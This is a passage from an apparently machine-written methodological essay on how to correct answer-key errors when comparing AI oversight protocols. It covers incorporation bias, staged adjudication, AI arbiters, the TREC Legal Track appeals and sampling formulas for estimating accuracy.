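Other studies that reviewed agreements give no clear guide to how many would be overturned. Li and colleagues' reviewers overturned none of the agreements they checked, while Guo's strict relabelling overturned 13% of the best classifier's apparent successes.

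Shared errors don't affect the comparison between the agent and the key, because they lower the accuracy of both equally. By the oncologists' verdicts, the agent was right about 17 more patients than the key, a lead of 4.4 percentage points. If the results table's count of 18 agent errors is correct instead, the lead is seven patients, or 1.8 points.

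## Adjudicators who see the answer they are judging

The calculations so far treat a fallible adjudicator as equally likely to err in favor of the overseer or the key. This is unlikely to be true if she reads the overseer's answer and reasoning before she decides. The answer being tested then helps set the standard it is scored against, a problem medical researchers call incorporation bias.

### Three different faults in a standard

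*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives an example from brain surgery. Surgeons drain excess fluid from the brain through a tube called a shunt, which sometimes fails. Mater and colleagues studied how well X-rays and CT scans detect a failing shunt, using the surgeons' decisions to operate as the standard. But the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. A scan that wrongly suggested a failure could therefore lead to an operation, which then counted as proof that the scan was right. Pavlou and colleagues think the choice of standard was reasonable, because no independent one existed, but it probably made the scans look more accurate than they were.

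A standard can also be inaccurate without any influence from the test. Ai and colleagues scored chest CT scans for COVID-19 against a single PCR test, which can miss early infections. The scans' measured specificity was only 25%, but some of the apparent false alarms may have been infections that PCR had missed. The scans had no effect on the PCR results. Errors in an answer key that experts write before an experiment are of this kind.

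Review bias arises when the person interpreting the standard knows the result of the test. Meadway and colleagues compared Doppler ultrasound with venograms (X-ray images of the veins) and didn't say whether the people reading the venograms knew the ultrasound results. A reader who knows the ultrasound found something may search the venogram harder for it.

These faults need different remedies. Hiding the ultrasound result from the venogram reader does no harm, because the venogram is supposed to be sufficient by itself. Hiding the scans from the surgeons would deprive them of evidence they needed. Hiding the CT scan from the laboratory would not improve PCR. An adjudicator who is supposed to work from textbooks but happens to know the overseer's answer is like the venogram reader, while one who weighs the overseer's argument as evidence is like the surgeons.

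### How the overseer's answer reaches the adjudicator

The argument for an answer can influence an adjudicator most directly. An overseer with an AI assistant can submit a fluent explanation along with her answer. A debate produces a transcript, half of it written to persuade a judge of something false. Debate relies on the opposing debater to expose false claims, so an adjudicator who receives only the winning side's case loses that protection.

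Knowing that somebody flagged the question can also influence an adjudicator. If she reviews only disputed answers, she may look for faults in the key that she would otherwise have let pass. When a disputed question has only two options, telling her the key's answer also tells her the overseer's. Recchia and colleagues describe a related problem they call an implicit consultancy effect, in which an evaluator who can guess what a capable model would say may lean towards that answer without seeing it.

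If the adjudicator consults the same AI assistant as the overseer, the assistant will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time, and she may take the repetition for confirmation. The adjudicator may also be an AI system related to the one under test. In Zanoli and colleagues' review of the data-pipeline test, an engineer made the final decisions but worked from diagnoses written by a model closely related to the one under test.

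### What people do with an AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment on confirmation bias resembles adjudication more closely than their first, because participants had time and outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each, on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, a participant estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Participants knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. It matched the key on 75% of the questions.

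Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research than before it, even on questions where that answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't prevent this. The research had some value, since people moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. But their final accuracy was about 73% to 74%, roughly what they would have scored by copying GPT-4.

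Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, since participants seem to have trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A question that misleads GPT-4 may also produce misleading search results. Ten people who did the research without any AI help provide a partial check. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, beating all 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is small and the researchers didn't assign people to it at random. Still, the results suggest that hiding the AI's answer may not make a typical adjudicator more accurate, but may make adjudicators' mistakes less alike, giving a panel a better chance of correcting them.

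In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured how often experts notice an AI's errors. EduPanel is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on matters such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but didn't mention having planted 26 errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score.

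The experts objected to the planted errors 44% of the time and to sound AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. The task was also easier than most adjudication, because the researchers kept only errors that an expert could detect from the video.

### Arguments can decide the ranking

An adjudicator who lets more wrong dissents through gives an advantage to any protocol that supplies her with arguments. Suppose that when she sees only the two answers, she decides 80% of disputes correctly. When a dissent comes with an argument, suppose she upholds 90% of the correct dissents and 56% of the wrong ones. Those are the shares of sound and planted scores that the EduPanel experts let pass without objection. Protocols X and Y would then receive these revised scores:

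| Dissents that come with an argument | X's revised score | Y's revised score | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protocol's | 96.0% | 95.7% | X by 0.3 points |
| Only Y's | 96.0% | 97.7% | Y by 1.7 points |
| Only X's | 97.8% | 95.7% | X by 2.1 points |
| Both protocols' | 97.8% | 97.7% | X by 0.1 points |

Y's true lead is 5.9 points in every row. The arguments raise both protocols' scores but make the adjudicator less accurate, and she now decides 74% of Y's disputes and 58% of X's correctly. If only one protocol supplies arguments, that protocol scores higher. Experiments that compare unaided judging with debate or an AI assistant risk this bias, because an unaided judge may leave only the letter of her chosen option.

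### Keys written with the AI's comments in view

The EduPanel study also shows the effect on a real key. One researcher set the final score for each video after reading the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and comments from the AI judge, which ran on Google's Gemini. Dong and colleagues recognised the risk and also scored the judge against a consensus of the experts' blind ratings, which the AI couldn't have influenced. They then ran the same system on a GPT model, whose comments the adjudicator hadn't used.

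| AI judge | Average error, key written with Gemini's comments | Average error, experts' blind consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini version | 0.55 points | 0.85 points |
| GPT version | 1.00 points | 0.87 points |

The two versions have almost the same error against the blind consensus, but against the adjudicated key Gemini's error is little more than half of GPT's. The final score differed from Gemini's in 47% of cases, so the adjudicator didn't simply copy Gemini. Some of the changes were also real corrections. But if the changes had mainly made the key more accurate, one would expect the GPT version's error to fall too, and it grew. The key seems to have moved towards Gemini's scores in particular.

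The choice of key also affects how useful the AI's help appears. Seeing the AI's comments reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points on the adjudicated key, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 on keys made from the blind ratings. Neither estimate is neutral. The blind keys include the experts' own unaided ratings, which makes their unaided work look more accurate than it was.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared two kinds of adjudicator. They selected 834 passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions, nearly all because the first reviewers had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 about whether the passage contained an error. Medical experts judged each passage, then read the comments from the reviewers and GPT-5 and could revise their judgments. Fact-checkers judged the same passages, but had to find published evidence and relate it to both the passage and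 the comments.

The experts found an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. The increase came from the 8% of judgements in which the expert had at first seen no error and the 12% in which the expert had wanted to do more research. All but two of the passages that needed research ended up marked as errors. The comments may have been right, since a reviewer who has spotted a mistake can save an expert a long search. But the researchers counted a passage as wrong if the expert had found an error at either stage, so the comments could raise the total but not lower it, even if they persuaded an expert that a passage was correct after all.

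In their final judgments, the medical experts found errors in 692 passages and the fact-checkers in 596. The two groups agreed on 73% of passages, which is only slightly better than chance when both find errors in most of them. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the first reviewers' comments may have swayed the experts more than the fact-checkers, who had to consult outside sources. The experts may also have noticed clinical problems that the fact-checkers missed. The study can't separate these explanations, but the choice of adjudicator changed the verdict on more than a quarter of the passages.

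GPT-5 benefited from having its objections reviewed. According to the key based on the experts' verdicts, 90% of the errors it reported were real. Cecil and Freedman then ran the same model nine more times with the same instructions, and the typical figure fell to 82%. The first run scored higher because the adjudicators had seen its objections and could add them to the key, whereas an objection in a later run counted as a false alarm unless the key already contained it.

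### AI arbiters

AI adjudicators are cheap, but the number of errors they find depends heavily on which system is used. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two AI replies. They used a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find the 450 test labels that seemed to conflict most with the labels on similar conversations. They then paired each one with the similar conversation whose label contradicted it most, and asked AI arbiters from three companies whether either label was objectively wrong.

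| Arbiter | Share of 448 pairs with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.2% |

All three arbiters gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. Gemini by itself judged 191 labels wrong. At least two arbiters agreed on 118, and all three on 38, so the count of errors in the key could vary fivefold depending on the rule for accepting them. Random variation probably explains little of the disagreement, because Gemini repeated its verdict on 90 of 99 pairs from a related audit. Song and colleagues think the arbiters differ mainly in how strict they are about calling a label wrong.

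To check the verdicts, they asked other models which reply was better. Qwen3.5-27B disagreed with 35% of all the test labels, 83% of those Gemini had rejected, and 95% of those all three arbiters had rejected. This support is weaker than it seems, because a closely related model had chosen the suspicious labels, and Qwen3.5-27B already disagreed with 65% of them before any arbiter had ruled.

The results show no sign that a model favours an arbiter from its own company. Google's Gemma3-12B disagreed with 73% of the labels that Google's Gemini rejected, 73% of those that Claude rejected and 79% of those that Llama rejected. But models from different companies learn from similar text, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that shared assumptions may account for some of the agreement. No humans checked the arbiters' verdicts.

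Hiding the overseer's answer from an AI arbiter doesn't solve this problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) use dental X-rays to explain why in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*. They found 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, and 33 of these used a person's reading of the same image as the standard. They found no case of a reader using the AI's output, so this wasn't incorporation bias. But when an inflamed area doesn't show up in the image, both the reader and the AI miss it, and the study counts their shared mistake as a success.

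One family of commercial dental systems detected 92.3% of the problem teeth when the standard was two people's reading of the same X-rays. In another study, the standard was specialists' reading of three-dimensional scans, done without knowing the X-ray results, and the systems detected 47.9%. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that only information the AI didn't use can remove errors of this kind. For an overseer's disputed answer, that might be a new measurement or a source her assistant couldn't access.

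### What blinding hides

An adjudicator who can't see the overseer's argument may never find the evidence that the key is wrong. One of the EduPanel videos says that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division called meiosis, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they worked alone, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI judge caught the mistake, but an adjudicator with only the experts' blind ratings would have had no reason to question them.

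The harm done by blinding adjudicators to the overseer's answer depends on what other evidence they have. The lexicographers who reviewed the word-sense test lost little by not seeing GPT-5.5's answers, because the sentence and the dictionary contained everything they needed. But on the question about Jupiter and Saturn, an adjudicator who consulted the same reference book as the question's author would uphold "Jupiter". She needs the later announcement of Saturn's new moons, but not the overseer's opinion of it. Experimenters could therefore give adjudicators the sources an overseer cites and withhold the overseer's reasoning. This would shield adjudicators from the overseer's rhetoric, but the overseer would still choose which sources they see.

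Another option is to present the case for both answers. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, this helped participants on the questions the model got wrong, probably because it made them less inclined to follow the model. Their odds on the model's preferred answer roughly tripled by the end, while the other participants' odds rose fivefold.

### Judging first and looking afterwards

A staged panel is meant to combine the benefits of blinding and disclosure. The adjudicator first answers the question without seeing the overseer's answer, and records her verdict and confidence. She then reads the overseer's case, preferably alongside the case for the key, and decides again. The experimenters report the scores under each verdict. The difference shows how much the overseer's case changed the scores, but not whether the changes in verdict were corrections or mistakes.

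Medical researchers have rarely done this. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel of experts decided each patient's diagnosis. It reported that 31% of the studies hid the result of the test under evaluation from the panel. Only two studies had the panel diagnose each patient twice, first without the test result and then with it. 83% of the studies left out some essential information about the panel's methods.

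*METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)* (Taylor, Mallett and colleagues, 2014) describes the plan for a trial comparing MRI with ultrasound in Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Different radiologists would interpret the two scans, each without knowing the other scan's result, but the panel that decided the final diagnosis would see both scans and six months of later medical records. Panel members would record how much confidence they placed in each test, so that the researchers could estimate the incorporation bias.

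Taylor and colleagues used staged disclosure for a different purpose, to measure how much each scan changes a doctor's mind. The doctor records a diagnosis, a level of confidence and a treatment plan from the clinical notes, then sees the findings of one type of scan and records all three again. The process is repeated four weeks later with another type of scan, and the order of the scans is randomized for each patient. Experimenters could use the same method to measure how much an overseer's answer, sources and argument each change an adjudicator's mind.

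Committing to a verdict first doesn't guarantee independence. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts also judged before reading any comments, yet they later reversed more than a third of their "no error" verdicts. The EduPanel experts revised much less often, changing 21% of their scores where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Few of them followed the planted errors or used the AI's good advice.

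### Key authors who defend their answers

When the adjudicator wrote the answer key, her reluctance to change her mind favours the key. She knows which answer is hers and may have a reputation to protect, so she is likely to look for flaws in the overseer's case. GPQA's validators had no such stake in the key, but their review also favoured it, because they read the question writer's explanation before deciding whether to concede.

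Suppose the key's authors reject every wrong dissent but admit only half of the errors that overseers point out. Protocol X's score rises from 93.5% to 94.5% and Protocol Y's from 89.4% to 92.9%, so X stays ahead even though it is the worse protocol. Y takes the lead only if the authors concede more than 82% of correct dissents. Authors often know best why they chose an answer, so excluding them would lose useful evidence. But they can argue for the key and leave the decision to someone who wrote neither answer.

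## Appeals by the teams being scored: the TREC Legal Track

Experimenters can also let the people being scored appeal, which means challenging entries in the answer key that affect their scores. These people have a good reason to look for errors that lowered their scores, but no reason to report errors that helped them, and some will put more work into appeals than others. There is an unusually detailed record of how such appeals turned out in the TREC Legal Track, a contest for legal search systems.

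The contest was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual comparison of search methods, sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its Legal Track dealt with discovery, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over the documents the other side requests.

### Searching Enron's email

In 2009 the organisers gave the teams 569,034 email messages from the failed energy company Enron, along with seven document requests from an invented fraud lawsuit. One request covered the destruction of evidence, and another covered football and betting on it. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) reports that 11 teams, eight of them commercial, submitted 24 sets of results, known as runs. Each run classified every message as relevant or not relevant to one request.

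For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant, and each team could consult the lawyer for up to ten hours before submitting. A label was therefore correct if it matched the Topic Authority's view. This makes the lawyer a more natural final judge than someone adjudicating a question of science or medicine, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's ruling.

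The organisers scored the runs on samples of about 2,700 to 4,000 messages per request. Assessors, mostly law students and staff from document-review firms, labelled the 49,285 emails and attachments in these samples. The organisers then showed each team the labels for its requests, its provisional scores, and each message's probability of being sampled, which determined its weight in the scores. Teams could appeal against any label, giving their reasons in writing, and the Topic Authority made a single, final ruling. Labels nobody appealed stayed in the key.

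### Most appeals succeeded

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, counted appeals against 2,976 labels, about 6% of the total. The Topic Authorities overturned 2,652 of them (89%). No team appealed for five of the 24 runs, but for each of the other 19, at least 70% of the appeals succeeded. In the previous year's smaller contest, teams appealed 966 of 13,339 labels and won about 80% of the time, according to OrcaTec's *TREC Legal Track 2008* (2009).

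In 2009 the Topic Authorities overturned 1,552 (28.8%) of the "relevant" labels and 1,100 (2.6%) of the "not relevant" ones. The percentages differ more than the counts because the assessors had marked nearly eight times as many documents "not relevant" as "relevant".

Appeals also exposed an assessor whose batch was unreliable. The assessor had marked 64% of it as relevant to a request about prepaid commodity deals, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. Many of the documents concerned other requests, such as the one about football, so the assessor may have been looking for anything relevant to any of the seven requests. The organisers dropped the whole batch, including the labels that nobody had appealed.

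### H5 and Applied Discovery

The companies H5 and Applied Discovery both answered the request about destroying evidence. H5 disagreed with the assessors on 240 documents and appealed 234 of them, while Applied Discovery disagreed on 1,455 and appealed none. The Topic Authority upheld 200 of H5's appeals, so by her ruling H5 was right in at least 83% of its 240 disagreements. Hedin, one of the organisers, worked for H5 but took no part in its entry.

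The track's main score, F1, combines recall (the share of all relevant messages that a team found) with precision (the share of the team's chosen messages that were relevant). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either recall or precision is low. Hedin and colleagues give only the final scores, but the scores before the appeals can be calculated from their sampling counts. H5's score rose from 0.17 to 0.80 after the appeals, and Applied Discovery's from 0.07 to 0.12.

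Applied Discovery gained without appealing because the organisers scored every team against the same revised key. Among the sampled messages that no team had chosen, the assessors had originally marked 18 as relevant. Each represented about 200 messages in the full collection, so all the teams had missed an estimated 3,700 relevant messages. After the appeals, only three such messages counted as relevant and the estimate fell to about 600, which raised every team's recall.

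H5 also gained from messages that no other team had chosen. The assessors had rejected 126 of these in the sample, and the Topic Authority reversed at least 98 of those decisions. The assessors had also rejected 742 messages that only Applied Discovery had chosen, but no other team had any reason to challenge those labels, and nobody checked them. If about 36% of those labels had been wrong, Applied Discovery's score would have equalled H5's. The true figure is probably much lower. The assessors had accepted 12 other messages that only Applied Discovery had chosen, and only two still counted as relevant after the Topic Authority ruled on the other teams' appeals.

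### Three new leaders

Appeals changed which team came first on three of the seven requests:

| Request | Team | Disagreements appealed | F1 before appeals | F1 after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | University of Waterloo | 95% | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| | Cleary Gottlieb and Backstop | 22% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| | Clearwell | 17% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| | University of Pittsburgh | None | 0.03 | 0.14 |
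| Deals under an accounting rule | University of Waterloo | 77% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| | Clearwell | 12% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Energy schedules and bids | Equivio | 68% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| | Clearwell | 10% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| | Integreon | None | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Clearwell led on all three requests before the appeals. After them, it lost the lead on each request to the team that had appealed the largest share of its disagreements. On three other requests, the team that had appealed the largest share also won, but it had been ahead from the start. The seventh request had too few appeals to give a reliable result.

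A team's appeals also affected its rivals' scores. On the accounting request, Clearwell appealed few labels, but its score more than doubled because Waterloo had challenged 576 of the 584 labels that the Topic Authority overturned. On the energy schedules request, Equivio had challenged 925 of the 932 overturned labels, and Clearwell's score fell. Many of these reversals removed "relevant" labels from messages that Clearwell had chosen, so the share of its messages that counted as relevant dropped from 52% to 32%. Clearwell had earned credit for those messages by repeating the assessors' errors. Discrepant resolution misses errors that a contestant shares with the answer key if it reviews only that contestant's disagreements, but a rival who answered differently has a reason to report them.

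Earlier research had generally found that search systems rank in much the same order whichever assessor's labels are used, but Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that large, systematic mistakes by assessors can greatly change the rankings. The Enron scores were particularly sensitive to mistakes because a few wrong labels on messages that no team had chosen could outweigh hundreds of others. All the scores are estimates from samples, and the differences before the appeals were mostly small, so some of the early leads may have been due to chance.

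### Better searchers or more persistent ones

Across the 24 runs, the share of disagreements appealed had a correlation of 0.862 with the gain in score. Hedin and colleagues measured the gain as a fraction of the largest improvement possible, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 counted as half. They warned that a team that understood the Topic Authority well would both search better and appeal better, so the correlation does not by itself show that teams won by being persistent. On five of the seven requests, the run with the highest rate of appeals had also agreed most with the assessors about which documents were relevant, and on four it had the highest success rate.

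The scores before the appeals support their caution. On each of the three requests where the leader changed, the eventual winner already had higher precision than Clearwell. Waterloo had 64% precision to Clearwell's 40% on the prepaid deals, and Equivio had 81% to Clearwell's 52% on energy schedules. The appeals therefore probably revealed real differences in quality, but they may also have exaggerated them, since nobody knows how much the teams that made few or no appeals would have gained from making more.

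Hedin and colleagues, who organised the track, considered the scores for Topic 206 (the request about Enron's contacts with financial analysts) still provisional after the appeals and said that nobody could draw valid conclusions from them. Only two teams had answered the request. One made no appeals, and the other appealed about 50 labels, although its largest run disagreed with the assessors on 1,067 documents. The Topic Authority upheld nearly all the appeals, which suggests that many of the remaining labels were also wrong. All 50 reversals removed a "relevant" label, so the team had corrected only one kind of error.

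### Errors or differences of opinion

Two careful lawyers may disagree about whether a message is relevant, so an overturned label isn't necessarily a mistake. Grossman and Cormack examined up to 50 reversals in each direction for each request. In 88% to 89% of cases, they judged that the Topic Authority was clearly right to overrule the assessor. Where the Topic Authority had added a "relevant" label, they considered 8% of the decisions arguable and 4% clearly wrong. Where it had removed one, they considered 3% arguable and 8% clearly wrong. These results surprised them because they had expected most disputes to be matters of opinion.

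Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying evidence, and Cormack had taken part in 2009 from the University of Waterloo, whose team lodged about half of the appeals. Both later helped to run the track. They acknowledged that they weren't independent of the contest and published the documents so that others could check their judgements. They looked only at successful appeals, so their figures don't cover labels that nobody appealed.

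A small blind test showed that the final rulings were less certain than the first results suggest. At Grossman's request, Cormack had reviewed the reversals and found ten rulings that he thought wrong or arguable. Grossman then judged those ten documents again without seeing the earlier labels. She confirmed five rulings, reversed three and called two arguable. She stood by four of the five rulings that had added a "relevant" label, but only one of the five that had removed one. She had first ruled with the appealing teams' written reasons in front of her, which may have influenced her. But these were the most doubtful cases in the sample, and ten are too few to show a pattern.

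Grossman and Cormack also argued that disagreement alone doesn't prove that a question has no right answer. They asked 11 people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, to pick out by eye which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. Each answer could be checked by measuring the T, yet the participants' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, and they disagreed with one another about as much as document reviewers do.

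e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) reports that other researchers concluded relevance is partly fuzzy. Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, found that detailed guidelines didn't make assessors agree significantly more with one another or with the track's official labels. That could mean the guidelines left real ambiguity, or that assessors applied them carelessly. Grossman and Cormack's results point to carelessness for the labels that teams appealed, which were probably the most obvious mistakes.

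### Errors that nobody appealed

Hedin and colleagues acknowledged that their margins of error assumed every unappealed label was correct. In *Assessor error in stratified evaluation* (2010), Webber, Oard and colleagues proposed sending a sample of labels to an authority and using its rulings to estimate how many of the other labels were wrong. Hedin was a co-author, and the track did something similar that year.

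*Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) describes the changes. Professional review firms did all the first-pass labelling and labelled about 10% of the sampled messages twice. The Topic Authorities ruled on 884 messages that nobody had appealed, as well as 1,718 that teams had appealed. They saw no written reasons and didn't know the first label or which messages came from appeals.

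The second labels showed how inconsistent the reviewers were. Of the 502 messages that a firm marked as relevant at least once, it marked only 253 as relevant both times. The firm followed the same guidelines for both readings, though it may have assigned different reviewers.

The Topic Authorities overturned 38.2% of the labels on appealed messages and 24.2% of those on the others. The organisers had deliberately included many messages on which the two readings conflicted, so the second figure overstates the error rate for unappealed labels as a whole. The rate varied widely with the type of message:

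| Unappealed messages in 2010 | Labels overturned |
|---|---|
| Labelled twice, with conflicting results | 51.5% |
| Labelled once, and chosen by at least one team | 23.9% |
| Labelled once as relevant, but chosen by no team | 20.0% |
| Labelled twice, with the same result | 7.5% |
| Labelled once as not relevant, and chosen by no team | 3.6% |

The second row suggests that appeals missed most of the labels a Topic Authority would have changed. The samples contained at least 8,000 messages of this kind that nobody appealed. At a rate of 23.9%, the Topic Authorities would have changed about 1,900 more labels, nearly three times the 656 they changed on appeal. The teams had usually disagreed with one another about these messages, so at least one team would normally have had a reason to appeal. Some of the 1,900 changes would have been mistakes, as Grossman's second look at her own rulings shows.

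The success rate for appeals was much lower in 2010 than in 2009, when it was at least 70% for every run with any appeals. Cormack and colleagues suggest that the Topic Authorities may have overlooked details that a written appeal would have pointed out. Written appeals might also have persuaded the earlier Topic Authorities to accept some weak cases. The two years are also hard to compare because the requests and assessors had changed, and because the 2010 figures count whole messages while the 2009 figures count individual documents. A team could win an appeal over one attachment without changing the label for the whole message.

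### Scoring both protocols on one revised key

Suppose the experimenters score Protocols X and Y on one shared key, and a perfect adjudicator corrects it after each appeal. The scores then depend on who appeals:

| Who appeals every dissent | Protocol X | Protocol Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.5% | 89.4% | −4.1 points |
| Only X | 95.5% | 91.4% | −4.1 points |
| Only Y | 90.5% | 96.4% | 5.9 points |
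| Both | 90.5% | 96.4% | 5.9 points |
| True accuracy | 87.5% | 93.4% | 5.9 points |

If both appeal every disagreement with the key, each score is 3.0 points too high, because on 30 questions both protocols repeat the key's error and nobody challenges it. The gap between the scores is still exactly right. When the protocols' answers differ, at least one disagrees with the key, so the adjudicator settles the question. Questions they answer the same way don't affect the gap. With separate reviews and separate keys, Y's lead would have been only 0.9 points.

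A shared key also makes the ranking less sensitive to the adjudicator's mistakes. If she decides a share *q* of disputes correctly, whichever side is right, Y's expected lead is 5.9 × (2*q* − 1) points, so Y is expected to lead as long as she is right more than half the time. If she is right 80% of the time, Y would lead by about 3.5 points with the shared key, whereas X would lead by 0.3 with separate reviews by the same adjudicator.

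This protection depends on people appealing. When only X appeals, the adjudicator corrects 20 errors in the key. Y was right on the same 20 questions, so both scores rise by 2.0 points and X stays ahead. Y's other 50 correct dissents still count as mistakes, and X keeps the credit it got for repeating the key's errors on those questions. Each appeal Y wins on these 50 questions gives Y one more correct answer and X one fewer, so Y takes the lead after winning 21.

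If X makes no appeals and Y's appeals are spread evenly over its disagreements with the answer key, Y must appeal more than 41% of those disagreements to score higher than X. In the 2009 contest, teams appealed more than 41% of their disagreements for only nine of the 24 runs.

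## Ways to re-adjudicate that keep comparisons fair

If experimenters can't rely on both sides to appeal, they have to choose which questions to reopen. Their choice determines how much work the review takes and what it can measure. The table shows the work needed for Protocols X and Y if each question takes half an hour, roughly as long as the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* took.

| Procedure | Questions to adjudicate | Hours per adjudicator | What it measures |
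|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original key | None | None | Agreement with the key |
| Review the questions on which X and Y differ | 59 to 131 | 30 to 66 | The gap between the protocols |
| Review every dissent and 200 shared agreements | 315 to 351 | 158 to 176 | The gap and each protocol's accuracy |
| Relabel every question | 1,000 | 500 | Agreement with the new labels |

The ranges arise because the example leaves open how far X's and Y's mistakes overlap on the questions where the key is right.

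### Keeping the original key

The easiest procedure is to leave the key unchanged, faults included, and report scores against it. The key predates the experiment, so no overseer's answer or argument can have influenced it. Researchers can compare a new protocol with ones that other teams tested years earlier. Nobody can choose corrections that favour a preferred protocol, even unintentionally.

For medical tests that have no trustworthy reference standard, the FDA recommends that test makers publish the original table of results, describe the method they compared against, and call the figures "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

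Agreement figures are less comparable than they look, though, because they depend on the mix of cases. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, the new test is positive for 90.9% of the patients who test positive on the established one. With four times as many healthy patients, the figure falls to 76.8%, although both tests perform exactly as before. Agreement can also differ between two oversight experiments that draw different questions from the same source, especially if one set is harder and contains more key errors.

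The original key is good enough for comparing two protocols when one leads by more than twice the share of wrong entries. The error in a protocol's score is *e*(*m* − *b*), which can't exceed *e* in either direction, so the key's errors alone can't produce a gap larger than 2*e*. Debate's lead of 10.4 points over consultancy in Michael and colleagues' experiment passes this test if the key was wrong only on the 3% of answers that debaters rated as probably or definitely wrong, which puts the limit at 6 points. It fails if the 10% they rated as arguable were also wrong, which raises the limit to 26 points. X's lead of 4.1 points fails because a tenth of the key is wrong, which puts the limit at 20 points.

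### Every dissent and a sample of agreements

Discrepant resolution inflates scores because nobody checks the agreements, so the direct remedy is to check some of them. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, credit the idea to Meier, who suggested it in 1998, and work out the statistics. In the simplest version, an adjudicator reviews every dissent and a random sample of the answers that match the key. The experimenters then assume that the unreviewed agreements are correct as often as the sampled ones:

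Estimated *T* = (*C* + *Ar*) / *N*

*N* is the number of questions, *C* is the number of dissents the adjudicator upholds, *A* is the number of answers that match the key, and *r* is the share of sampled matching answers that she finds correct.

For Protocol X, *C* is 20 and *A* is 935. A perfect adjudicator will on average find 91.4% of the sampled agreements correct, which gives (20 + 855) / 1,000, or 87.5%, the protocol's true accuracy. For Protocol Y, *C* is 70, *A* is 894 and *r* averages 96.6%, which gives 93.4%, also its true accuracy.

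Any single sample may contain a few too many errors or too few. For a sample of *n* agreements, the standard error (the typical size of this chance error) is

(*A*/*N*) √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 200 agreements from each protocol, that comes to about 1.85 points for X and 1.14 for Y. The formula somewhat overstates the error here because the sample is a sizeable part of the agreements. But experimenters usually want to generalise beyond their own questions. The full formula of Hawkins and colleagues treats the 1,000 questions as a sample from a larger collection, and gives about 1.9 points for X and 1.3 for Y.

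The method can save a lot of work. In an invented example from Hawkins and colleagues, 3,000 patients take both a new test and an established one. Checking 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results, 800 in all, estimates the new test's sensitivity to within about 1.4 points. They calculate that random selection would require 1,450 checks for the same precision. They checked only a sample of the disagreements, as they did with the agreements, which would help experimenters whose overseers disagree with the answer key hundreds of times.

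Alonzo and Pepe similarly suggest retesting only some specimens for their composite standard. In the chlamydia data, retesting half of the specimens that were negative on both culture and the antigen test would have raised the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by only 15%. They would still expect laboratories to retest every specimen that was positive only on the new test, because these are few and matter most to clinicians.

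Experimenters have to weight the results, as the formula does. If they pooled X's 65 dissents with its 200 sampled agreements, they would find about 203 correct answers out of 265, an accuracy of 77%. That is more than ten points too low, because dissents make up about a quarter of the reviewed answers but only 6.5% of all of X's answers.

One shared sample can work better than separate samples for comparing two protocols. The adjudicator reviews every question on which either protocol dissented, plus a sample of 200 questions on which both matched the key. In the example, both protocols match the key on between 849 and 885 questions, including the 30 on which both repeat its error. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.1 points. The gap between them has no sampling error, because the protocols are right or wrong together wherever both match the key. With separate samples, the gap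 would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

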